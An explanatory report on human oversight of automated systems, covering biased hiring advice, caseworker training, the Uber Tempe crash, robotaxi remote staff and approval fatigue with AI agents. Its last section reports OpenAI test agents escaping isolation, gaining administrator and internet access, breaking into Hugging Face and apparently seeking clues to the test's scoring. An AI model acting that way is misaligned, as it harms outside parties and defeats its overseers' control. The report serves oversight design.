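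The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with them. The participants saw their role as representing their employer, and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines. When company interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

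Thirteen volunteers is a small sample, but the experiment contained the same conflict between earning more and avoiding discrimination. In the researchers' tests, the generic system was right about 91% of the time and the fair one about 85%, so participants who rejected discriminatory advice risked earning less. Employers create a similar conflict when they pay recruiters or lenders by results and also ask them to guard against discrimination.

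Participants in a second experiment agreed much more closely with biased advice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 online participants four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men with equivalent qualifications. The fifth was unqualified and was included to check whether participants were paying attention. Without AI, or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant preference for either group.

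| Simulated AI's advice for high-status jobs | Chance that participants chose more white than non-white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% |
| Recommends only the white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favours non-white candidates | 25% |
| Recommends only the non-white candidates | 9% |

*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), a University of Washington press release, describes a study in which participants' choices under moderate bias did not differ significantly from the AI's rate of recommendation. The researchers based the moderate bias in favour of white candidates on the preferences of real language models. Under extreme bias, participants' choices were slightly less biased than the AI's recommendations. Even participants who rated the advice as poor shifted their choices towards it.

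The results of the two experiments probably differ in large part because of what participants could go on besides the AI's advice. Wilson and colleagues made the candidates equally good, so the AI's advice could break a tie and participants lost nothing by taking it. The Commission's applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and the choice affected the professionals' pay. The Commission's researchers had also warned about the generic system's bias, while Wilson and colleagues revealed the purpose of their study only afterwards. Neither experiment varied participants' time or authority, so neither shows how much extra time or authority would help.

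No single choice in the Washington experiment looked wrong. A recruiter who interviews two white candidates and one Black candidate from four equally good ones can defend her decision, and the bias appears only when someone counts the results of many such decisions. Spotting discrimination in the benefits office is likewise mostly a job for whoever monitors all its decisions together.

The benefits office can give each caseworker clear permission to disagree with the system. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019 when two sets of income records didn't match. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but management set targets for how many they issued, and many employees processed them without proper review. The office could avoid this by stating in writing that a correct decision matters more than the number of claims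 cleared, and that caseworkers don't need a manager's approval to override the system. It should also not count overrides against them in appraisals.

Overseers who are allowed to override a system also need criteria for when to do so. For example, a caseworker should override a recommendation if a document contradicts a fact the recommendation relies on, but not because a claimant seems deserving when the rules leave no discretion. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its experiment, recommends such guidelines and suggests showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

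### What training should contain

The AI Act requires trained overseers but doesn't set a syllabus. The EDPS recommends that training cover at least the topics below; the examples are for the benefits office.

| Topic | Example for a caseworker |
|---|---|
| What the system does and where its limits are | It reads payslips well but often misreads irregular income |
| Real cases in which it failed | It counted a one-off holiday payment as monthly income |
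| The steps of the review | She enters her own decision before opening the recommendation |
| The tools for correcting or stopping it | She knows how to reverse a refusal that has already gone out |
| The purpose of the review and the errors that matter most | Wrongful refusals do more harm than small overpayments |
| How to judge cases without one clear answer | She has agreed criteria for deciding whether two people share a household |

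The EDPS also wants training to suit people with different levels of experience. Someone who has handled claims for 15 years needs to learn about the software, while a new recruit also needs to learn about benefits. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers used a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. They knew a great deal about violence and crime, but reportedly often had too little training to interpret the tool's scores.

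Seeing the system fail during training appears to help overseers resist automation bias. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced this bias. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested the idea in a simulated control room where an automated aid diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still incompletely. The experiment had only 24 participants, and people who check more don't always catch more errors.

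Caseworkers would take a long time to see enough of the system's errors in ordinary work. If the system gets 5% of claims wrong, a caseworker has to review about 400 claims to see 20 errors, which takes 40 hours at six minutes a claim. A trainer could instead give her 20 past claims that the system got wrong and 20 that it got right, which she could work through in four hours. Training all 20 caseworkers this way would take 80 hours of their time, less than 3% of the hours they work between them in a month.

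The trainer should mix the system's failures with its successes and tell caseworkers the real error rate afterwards, because someone who has just seen the system fail half the time may start to override correct recommendations. The failures should also come early, before a run of successes builds trust, as such a run was meant to do in the mammography experiment.

Evidence for training against social bias is weaker. Before choosing candidates, some participants in a study by Wilson and colleagues took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. These participants' choices moved away from racial stereotypes by about 13%. But this was a trend within a broader interaction, and no individual comparison was statistically significant. The test is easy to add to a course, but an office shouldn't rely on it to stop caseworkers adopting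 a system's bias.

### Losing skill and keeping it

Training can't replace the practice that people lose when a system does the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, applies Bainbridge's old argument to knowledge workers. It asks when a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts loses the ability to notice an important omission. It also suggests that more capable AI can weaken oversight, because people hand more of the work to it. The article presents no measurements of lost skill.

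In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured whether doctors found fewer adenomas when working without AI after it had been introduced. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, and doctors look for them during a colonoscopy by examining the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but continued to perform some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

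If the AI caused the drop, doctors had lost skill within three months. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were tired or had less time. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients might explain that. Lost skill alone would not obviously explain it, since those doctors had the AI's help.

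The study involved 19 experienced doctors, so it also can't show what happens to people who learn the job with AI from the start, who may be at greater risk because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. To separate the effect of AI from that of workload, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test them all without it.

An office can have caseworkers practise deciding claims without the system before that trial is done. Pilots regularly fly without the autopilot, and the World Economic Forum article recommends similar practice for people who work with AI. The benefits office could pick 200 random claims a month and have caseworkers decide 10 each without seeing a recommendation. At 18 minutes a claim, this would take 60 hours, or 2% of the month's working time. A supervisor could then compare the decisions with the system's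 output, discuss the disagreements and keep an up-to-date estimate of how often caseworkers make mistakes without the system.

The review screen described earlier already gives caseworkers some of this practice, because they record a decision before they see the recommendation. But most of the claims they review there are doubtful or likely to be refused. Adding randomly chosen claims would keep them familiar with ordinary cases, which new caseworkers especially need to see. Nobody has established how much practice is enough, so the office should track how often caseworkers make errors when deciding without the recommendation, and add more practice if that rate rises.

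### When the overseer takes the blame

An overseer without enough time, skill or authority can still be held responsible for the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may likewise take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

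One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. A valve stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misjudged the state of the reactor, and much of the early blame fell on them. The idea doesn't excuse every operator, and it applies less clearly to the test driver of an Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, who was reportedly watching television on her phone.

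Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. As a result, he says, the policies give false reassurance about flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. The Polish case partly supports him, because the ministry could point to counsellors' formal power of override, which they had little time or encouragement to use. But it doesn't show that counsellors would have failed if they had been given more time and encouragement.

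The EDPS recommends that an organisation look for the underlying causes of a failure before it blames the operator. Suppose a caseworker with one minute per claim approves a wrongful refusal, and the claimant loses her home. Besides who approved the refusal, investigators need to know how many claims the caseworker had that day, what her manager had told her about overrides, and how often her colleagues catch similar errors in the same time. She may well be at fault if her colleagues usually catch them, but if they rarely do, disciplining her won't help later claimants.

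## Stopping a system and handing control to people

If caseworkers can't catch a system's errors by reviewing individual claims, the benefits office may have to switch the system off. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to stop a high-risk system in a safe state, but a stop button only helps an office that has prepared to use it. The office needs a trigger, such as an error rate above a set limit, and a person with the authority to stop the system without asking anyone first. It also needs a safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm, and people who can take over the system's work.

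Switching off the claims software is safe only if existing payments continue and someone decides the new claims. About 500 claims arrive each working day, and if nobody decides them, people go without money they are entitled to. After two weeks, about 5,000 claimants would be waiting, ten times the number whose claims the system gets wrong in a month.

If a car's driving software shuts down at 60 km/h, nobody is steering, and the car is in danger within seconds. Braking to a halt in a busy lane may also cause a crash, so either the software or a person has to keep driving until the car reaches a safe place.

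### Handover as a time budget

A person who takes over has to notice the warning, understand the situation, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 83 metres during a five-second takeover, and then needs roughly another 20 metres to stop under firm braking.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Each time ran from the warning, or from the critical event if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 22 metres. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over, which supports having them rehearse.

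Some of the longest times were long only because drivers weren't in a hurry. In the slowest case, they had a 60-second countdown. Only five of the studies used real cars, and people may behave differently in a simulator, where a late reaction can't hurt them.

An average is also a poor basis for a safety limit. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, drivers took 3.98 seconds on average to take over, but the slowest took 16.3. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found no single takeover time that fits every situation. Researchers often give distracted drivers 7 seconds, which some of the evidence suggests is too short, and studies recommend allowing anywhere from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long a driver will need and adding a buffer. In the studies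 they compared, the buffer averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time. Drivers may mistake much longer warnings for false alarms.

Drivers who take over from an automated car need time to regain control after they press the takeover button. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, though one driver needed 21.2 seconds to regain it. A fast takeover can also mean that the driver hasn't yet looked at the road. In *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover*, between 18% and 26% of participants took over before looking back at the road when they had received no earlier request to watch it, compared with fewer than 3% when they had.

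*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* describes road tests in which two cars alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving their lane. According to research cited in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers in some situations have almost no chance of stabilising the car after a takeover, and the car should stop itself instead of handing over control.

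### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

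| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
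| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. The system had detected her in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road.

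Uber had built in the one-second delay because it feared the car would brake violently for hazards that didn't exist. The operator was supposed to deal with real hazards, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Braking at once would not have helped much, because the system limited how sharply it could slow the car. A rough calculation from those limits gives an impact speed of about 57 km/h even then. The more serious failure came earlier, in the four seconds when the system was tracking the pedestrian without recognising the danger.

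The alert came too late for the operator to take over and stop the car. At its speed before the crash, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, a distance it would have covered in 1.1 seconds without braking. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would therefore have needed a warning almost four seconds before impact. An operator who was watching the road would not have needed a warning. The NTSB estimated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

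But the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The board called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that develops when a system rarely fails.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's driving system was on. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the braking system had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but an independent test on a closed course also found that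 the standard car avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed sharply before hitting it.

The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber's testing division had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising operators ineffectively and failing to guard against complacency, and it attributed all of these failures to a poor safety culture. The division had no dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017 it had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one, partly so that it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. The board also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

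In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators using their phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Dismissing people who get caught doesn't make it any easier for the rest to watch a mostly reliable system.

### Remote staff for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless taxis employ people to help the cars remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) describes how seven American companies use such staff. When a car can't proceed, or its software has low confidence in how to, it sends a request to a remote worker, who may answer a question or approve a manoeuvre. The software generally keeps control of the steering and brakes. Tesla also lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 16 km/h. Waymo told Congress that some of its American staff could prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at about 3 km/h, but had never done so outside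 training (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026).

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its paper *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. The company also reported more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the assistants spent all their time on duty helping cars, they would average less than two minutes per ride, so they can't be watching every car the way the Tempe operator was supposed to watch hers.

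Remote help can work with so few people if the car can make itself safe before it needs an answer. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are designed to enter a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over, if they can't reach a remote worker in time. Uber's system, by contrast, relied on a person to make the car safe. The companies' approach fails if the car can't find a safe place by itself or doesn't detect that it needs help.

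Markey's report also criticises communication delays. Among the companies that gave figures, the average one-way delay ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. A car moving at 60 km/h travels five metres in 300 milliseconds. The delay matters much less when the car is stationary. Even with a perfect connection, a worker who has just joined the call could not prevent a crash two seconds away.

The companies said their software would reject dangerous advice. But in an incident the NTSB investigated, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The report lists a slow connection and the worker's unfamiliarity with American traffic rules as possible factors but does not establish either. About half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas and need only a local driving licence.

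One incident doesn't give an error rate. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders can't calculate how often requests lead to bad advice. Markey's report contains no crash rates either. Even a low crash rate for the whole service would not show how much the staff contributed to safety, since the software does nearly all the driving. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate the companies' practices.

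### A stop plan for the benefits office

The benefits office has days to respond to a fault, while a driver has seconds, but those days can easily pass before anyone notices it. If a software update raises the system's error rate from 5% to 15%, the system makes 50 more wrong recommendations a day, or 250 in a working week. The office therefore needs a quick warning sign as well as a reliable one, and a response plan agreed in advance.

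| Part of the plan | What the office has decided |
|---|---|
| Audit trigger | At least 10 wrong recommendations in the weekly random sample of 100 claims |
| Daily trigger | Recommended refusals at least 50% above their average over the previous 20 working days |
| Fault trigger | The same software fault confirmed in five claims |
| Decision-maker | Karin Holt, head of claims, or her deputy, Daniel Marsh; the IT duty officer stops the system if neither answers within an hour |
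| Caseworkers' power | Any caseworker can pause the system for one type of claim until the end of the day |
| Safe state | The system makes no recommendations or decisions; existing benefits continue; unfinished claims go to caseworkers |
| Manual capacity | 20 caseworkers, 7.5 hours a day each, 18 minutes a claim: 500 claims a day |
| Long delays | A provisional payment after 10 working days without a decision, if the law allows it |
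| Restart | Holt approves it in writing after staff have found the cause and tested the repair on past claims |
| Rehearsal | Tuesday 19 January 2027, then every six months |

The audit trigger is a compromise between false stops and missed problems. A system that still gets 5% of claims wrong would reach 10 errors by chance about three times in two years. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the trigger would have about a 55% chance of catching it in any given week and about an 80% chance within two weeks. Raising the limit to 12 errors would cut false stops to about one every four or five years, but the chance of catching a doubled error rate in a given week would fall to 30%. The lower limit makes sense if the office can work without the system for a few days. If each stop left thousands of people without money, managers would soon find reasons to ignore the trigger.

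The daily count is faster but less reliable, because refusals can also rise after a change in the benefit rules. Holt could have caseworkers check 20 of the new refusals the same morning and restart the system if they find nothing unusual. She should not be able to raise a limit on the day the system reaches it. A manager under pressure will be tempted to wait for another week's figures, because the disruption from stopping is immediate and visible, while the errors it prevents are hard to see.

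Deciding new claims manually would take all 20 caseworkers the whole day, leaving no time for appeals or training. If the office had cut its staff to seven, those caseworkers could decide only 175 claims a day, and 3,250 people would be waiting after ten working days. An office that dismisses most of its caseworkers to save money therefore loses its safe state. It could contract temporary staff, but they would need to know the benefit rules before the system stopped.

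On the rehearsal day, the office switches the system off and counts how many claims its caseworkers decide. If a claim takes them 25 minutes instead of 18, they will decide 360 that day, and the plan has to allow for a backlog that grows by 140 a day. The office should also use the rehearsal to test whether existing payments continue and whether the duty officer knows how to stop the system.

Stopping the system doesn't correct the decisions it has already influenced. After a real stop, caseworkers should recheck claims decided since the last satisfactory audit, starting with refusals. The organization also has to fix whatever let the errors through. Uber halted its road tests the day after the Tempe crash and resumed them nine months later, at no more than 40 km/h. By then it had changed how the system tracked pedestrians and put a second person back in the car, and it kept Volvo's emergency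 braking on. A camera system now sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and any employee could ask for testing to stop.

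## Overseeing AI agents

The claims software makes one recommendation per claim, so the benefits office can count its errors and switch it off if there are too many. An AI agent is harder to oversee because it takes a series of actions to complete a task, such as searching records, running code or sending messages. Suppose the office gives each of its 20 caseworkers an agent that collects missing evidence. The agent looks up records, writes to employers and landlords, and updates the claimant's file. Someone has to decide which of these actions a person should review before the agent takes them.

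### Four thousand approvals a day

Requiring AI agents to ask before they act can produce more requests than an office has time to review properly. Suppose an office has 20 agents, each agent asks for 200 approvals a day, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, such as sending a claimant's medical report to her former employer. The office then gets 4,000 requests a day, four of them dangerous. At ten seconds each, answering them takes 11 hours, longer than one person's working day, and the reviewer doesn't have time to open attachments. At one minute each, the office would need nine full-time reviewers.

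If every caseworker answers her own agent's requests, she spends only 33 minutes a day on them. But she sees a dangerous request only about once a week, among 1,000 others, and by then she is in the habit of approving them.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the consequence with two imaginary safeguards. One sends its reviewer five requests, and she reads each carefully. The other sends hundreds, and by the three-hundredth routine request its reviewer approves a malicious action without reading it. Sending more requests can therefore be less safe. Suppose a reviewer who answers all 4,000 of the office's daily requests catches one of the four dangerous ones. If a filter sent her only 100 requests, including three of the dangerous ones, and she caught 80% of those three, she would stop an average of 2.4 a day, despite never seeing the fourth.

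In the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who work with agents said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. A tool that learns from past approvals which actions to allow could therefore treat approvals given out of tiredness as real consent.

Even an alert reviewer may miss a dangerous action, because the information that makes it dangerous may lie outside the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. A request to open a list of claimants' addresses looks harmless, and so does a request to email a contractor an hour later. Only a reviewer who remembers the first request can see that the email might contain the addresses. An agent may also keep trying after a caseworker refuses an action, because, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*,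 designers build agents to look for another way when a person refuses permission.

### How often people approve, interrupt and delegate

The AI developer Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on these habits, mostly from its coding agent, Claude Code. Users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests, according to accounts of a March 2026 Anthropic post by gu-log (2026), a technology blog, and Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter. gu-log's conclusion that manual approval is "security theater in practice" doesn't follow from this percentage, because even a perfect reviewer at the benefits office would approve 99.9% of requests. Users who approve 93% refuse far more often than danger alone would require, presumably because the agent has chosen a bad way to do the task. The missing figure is how many of the approved requests were harmful.

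Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic takes this to mean that, with experience, people move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

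That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting to begin with. Many interruptions also had little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%), and in another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. On complex tasks, the agent stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. These questions help when the agent is unsure, but it is unlikely to ask when it is confidently wrong.

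Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where errors are presumably harder to spot. Anthropic classified the actions with its own model, which had no access to checks that customers carried out elsewhere. About half the actions were in software engineering, where people can undo many mistakes. A benefits office that uses agents to send letters and stop payments should expect a higher share of irreversible actions.

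Delegating work to AI agents can cause harm, though the available reports don't show how often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, some to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

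### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of current agents damages the human oversight their safety depends on. Tests before deployment can't cover every sequence of actions an agent might take, and a finished output may not show mistakes made along the way, so someone has to supervise the agent while it works. This is usually the user, who also has their own work to do.

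The person overseeing an agent has to follow its plans, reasoning, tool use and messages, which come faster than she can read them, so she relies on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because she loses practice, in the way Bainbridge described, and approves more, which leaves her even less involved.

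Overseeing AI agents may create a feedback loop, because developers use people's reactions to train and evaluate agents. If a tired reviewer's quick approval counts as success, training could favour whatever tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The agent would then become harder to oversee, even though no one intended it.

The account of overloaded users fits the interviews and the approval figures. The evidence for the claim about lost ability is weaker, because much of it concerns older kinds of automation or people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervise agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on oversight has mostly dealt with conventional AI. A stronger test would follow people who oversee agents for several months and compare them with similar people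 who don't. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop potential and do not demonstrate it in any product.

Their remedies fall to both developers and deployers. Developers should have the agent stop for explicit verification before a consequential step, group related actions so that a person can judge them together, and sometimes ask the reviewer what assumption her approval depends on. Deployers should provide breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. They should also avoid appointing an overseer who gains from approving. For example, a caseworker with a target for cleared claims gains each time she lets her agent continue, so the benefits office could have a colleague decide on the agent's riskier requests.

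Mitchell and colleagues also want organisations to measure oversight itself. Warning signs would include reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and reviewers who stop asking for more information as the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this amounts to workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to appraise staff, and that people may change how they work just to score well. They draw on research into the individual techniques, but some of their ideas are new, and they have not tested the combination.

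One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. The difference is real, but Anthropic's figures on interruptions suggest that users are already adapting to some extent. Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools help, but point out that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session.

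### Alternatives to approving every action

An office that gives up on approving everything has several options. Each directs people's attention somewhere and leaves something else unseen.

| Arrangement | What people decide | What remains unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Which records and tools the agent can use | Bad or unrequested actions within the permissions |
| Approval of irreversible actions only | Whether to send, pay or delete | Reversible mistakes that nobody reverses in time |
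| Plans approved in advance | Whether the proposed steps make sense | Departures from the plan, and what the agent misreads later |
| Automated monitoring | What to do about the actions it flags | Dangerous actions that the monitor misses |
| Logs reviewed later | Whether past actions were right | All harm until it has happened, and anything the log leaves out |

*Narrow permissions* require no attention while the agents work. If the agents can't send anything outside the office, nobody has to watch for a misdirected medical report, but caseworkers must write to employers themselves. Permissions are also better at limiting what an agent can access than what it does with that access. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* saw agents do more than they had been asked to do without crossing any boundary. For example, an agent with permission to correct a claimant's address might also change her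 partner's.

*Approval of irreversible actions* cuts the number of requests sharply. If 0.8% of the office's 4,000 requests were irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, reviewers would see 32 a day, and spending ten minutes on each would take a little over five hours. The actual number would probably be higher, because agents tend to ask permission for their riskier actions. Someone also has to decide which actions count as reversible. Staff can correct a wrong income figure in seconds, but if it leads to a refusal before anyone notices, the claimant may miss a rent payment.

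Reviewers can do more than approve or reject an agent's action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a product from Amazon Web Services that either requires simple confirmation or returns control to a person, who can change the details of an action before it goes ahead. With the second option, a caseworker could remove the medical report and still send the letter.

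*Approving plans* lets a reviewer see how the steps fit together, which is hard to see from single requests. If each agent proposes ten plans a day and each plan takes three minutes to read, the office spends ten hours on them, about as long as on 4,000 ten-second approvals. The time is better spent, but the agent writes its plan before it reads the documents. A document can contain an error that changes what the agent does, or instructions that someone has planted to misdirect it. The office would have to require a new approval before the agent departs from its plan, and would need a way to detect when it does.

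*Automated monitoring* is the most direct reply to Mitchell and colleagues, because software can read every action without fatigue. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model replaces the human approver. In OpenAI's "auto-review", another model checks actions that need special permission, and risky ones are either blocked or referred to the user. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that he considers auto mode better than constant human approval, but he points out that it would still not have prevented the action in 11% of cases.

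If the office's monitor missed the same share, about two dangerous actions a week would get past it. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, staff would receive about 44 alerts a day, three or four of them real. At five minutes each, they could check them all in less than four hours. This is a much better use of their time than 4,000 approvals, but eleven alerts in twelve would still be false, and people learn to ignore alarms when most are false.

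Monitoring doesn't remove the need for skilled people, because someone has to judge the alerts, which will include the hardest cases. Mitchell and colleagues would use automated checks for properties that need no human judgment, and suggest that "guardian agents" could watch for signs that a reviewer is losing focus. Their argument conflicts less with the case for monitoring than it first appears to, because monitoring determines what people look at, while practice, rest and authority affect how well they deal with it.

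*Reviewing logs* is the least expensive method, but it also prevents the least harm. If staff checked a random 40 of the 4,000 actions each day, they would find a dangerous one about once every 25 working days. Logs are more useful for finding patterns and, after an alert, for reconstructing what happened, as long as staff read the record of actions rather than the agent's own summary, which can leave out its failures.

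It would be sensible to give the evidence-gathering agents narrow access to records, have a person approve every letter that leaves the office, and use a monitor to check the agents' other actions. Reviewing a daily sample of the actions the monitor doesn't flag would help estimate what it misses. Somebody must also be ready to act on alerts, which was a weak point at OpenAI.

### How OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face unstopped

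In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but many began communicating with each other and accessing the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and employs Mitchell and Ghosh.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR believes the agents were mainly looking for clues to how the test scored their answers. One person spending ten seconds on each message or file would have needed 194 hours to read them all.

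People had noticed parts of this behaviour well before the attack. The table is based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's longer technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Leaders of the July response remain unaware of the board's existence |
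| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the test and to the agents' message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator access to an internal service | They take the service offline and rebuild it; tests resume on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion | It removes the intruder and goes public on 16 July |
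| 17 July | OpenAI learns of the intrusion | It asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion | It informs Hugging Face and blocks the test |

OpenAI began stopping the runs eight days after the attack started, three weeks after the June alert and more than seven weeks after the first sighting. The alert on 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems, and only the investigation that followed led to Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, but METR does not know why. OpenAI took longer to shut down the whole family of internal models. It reported the shutdown complete by 23 July, then found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

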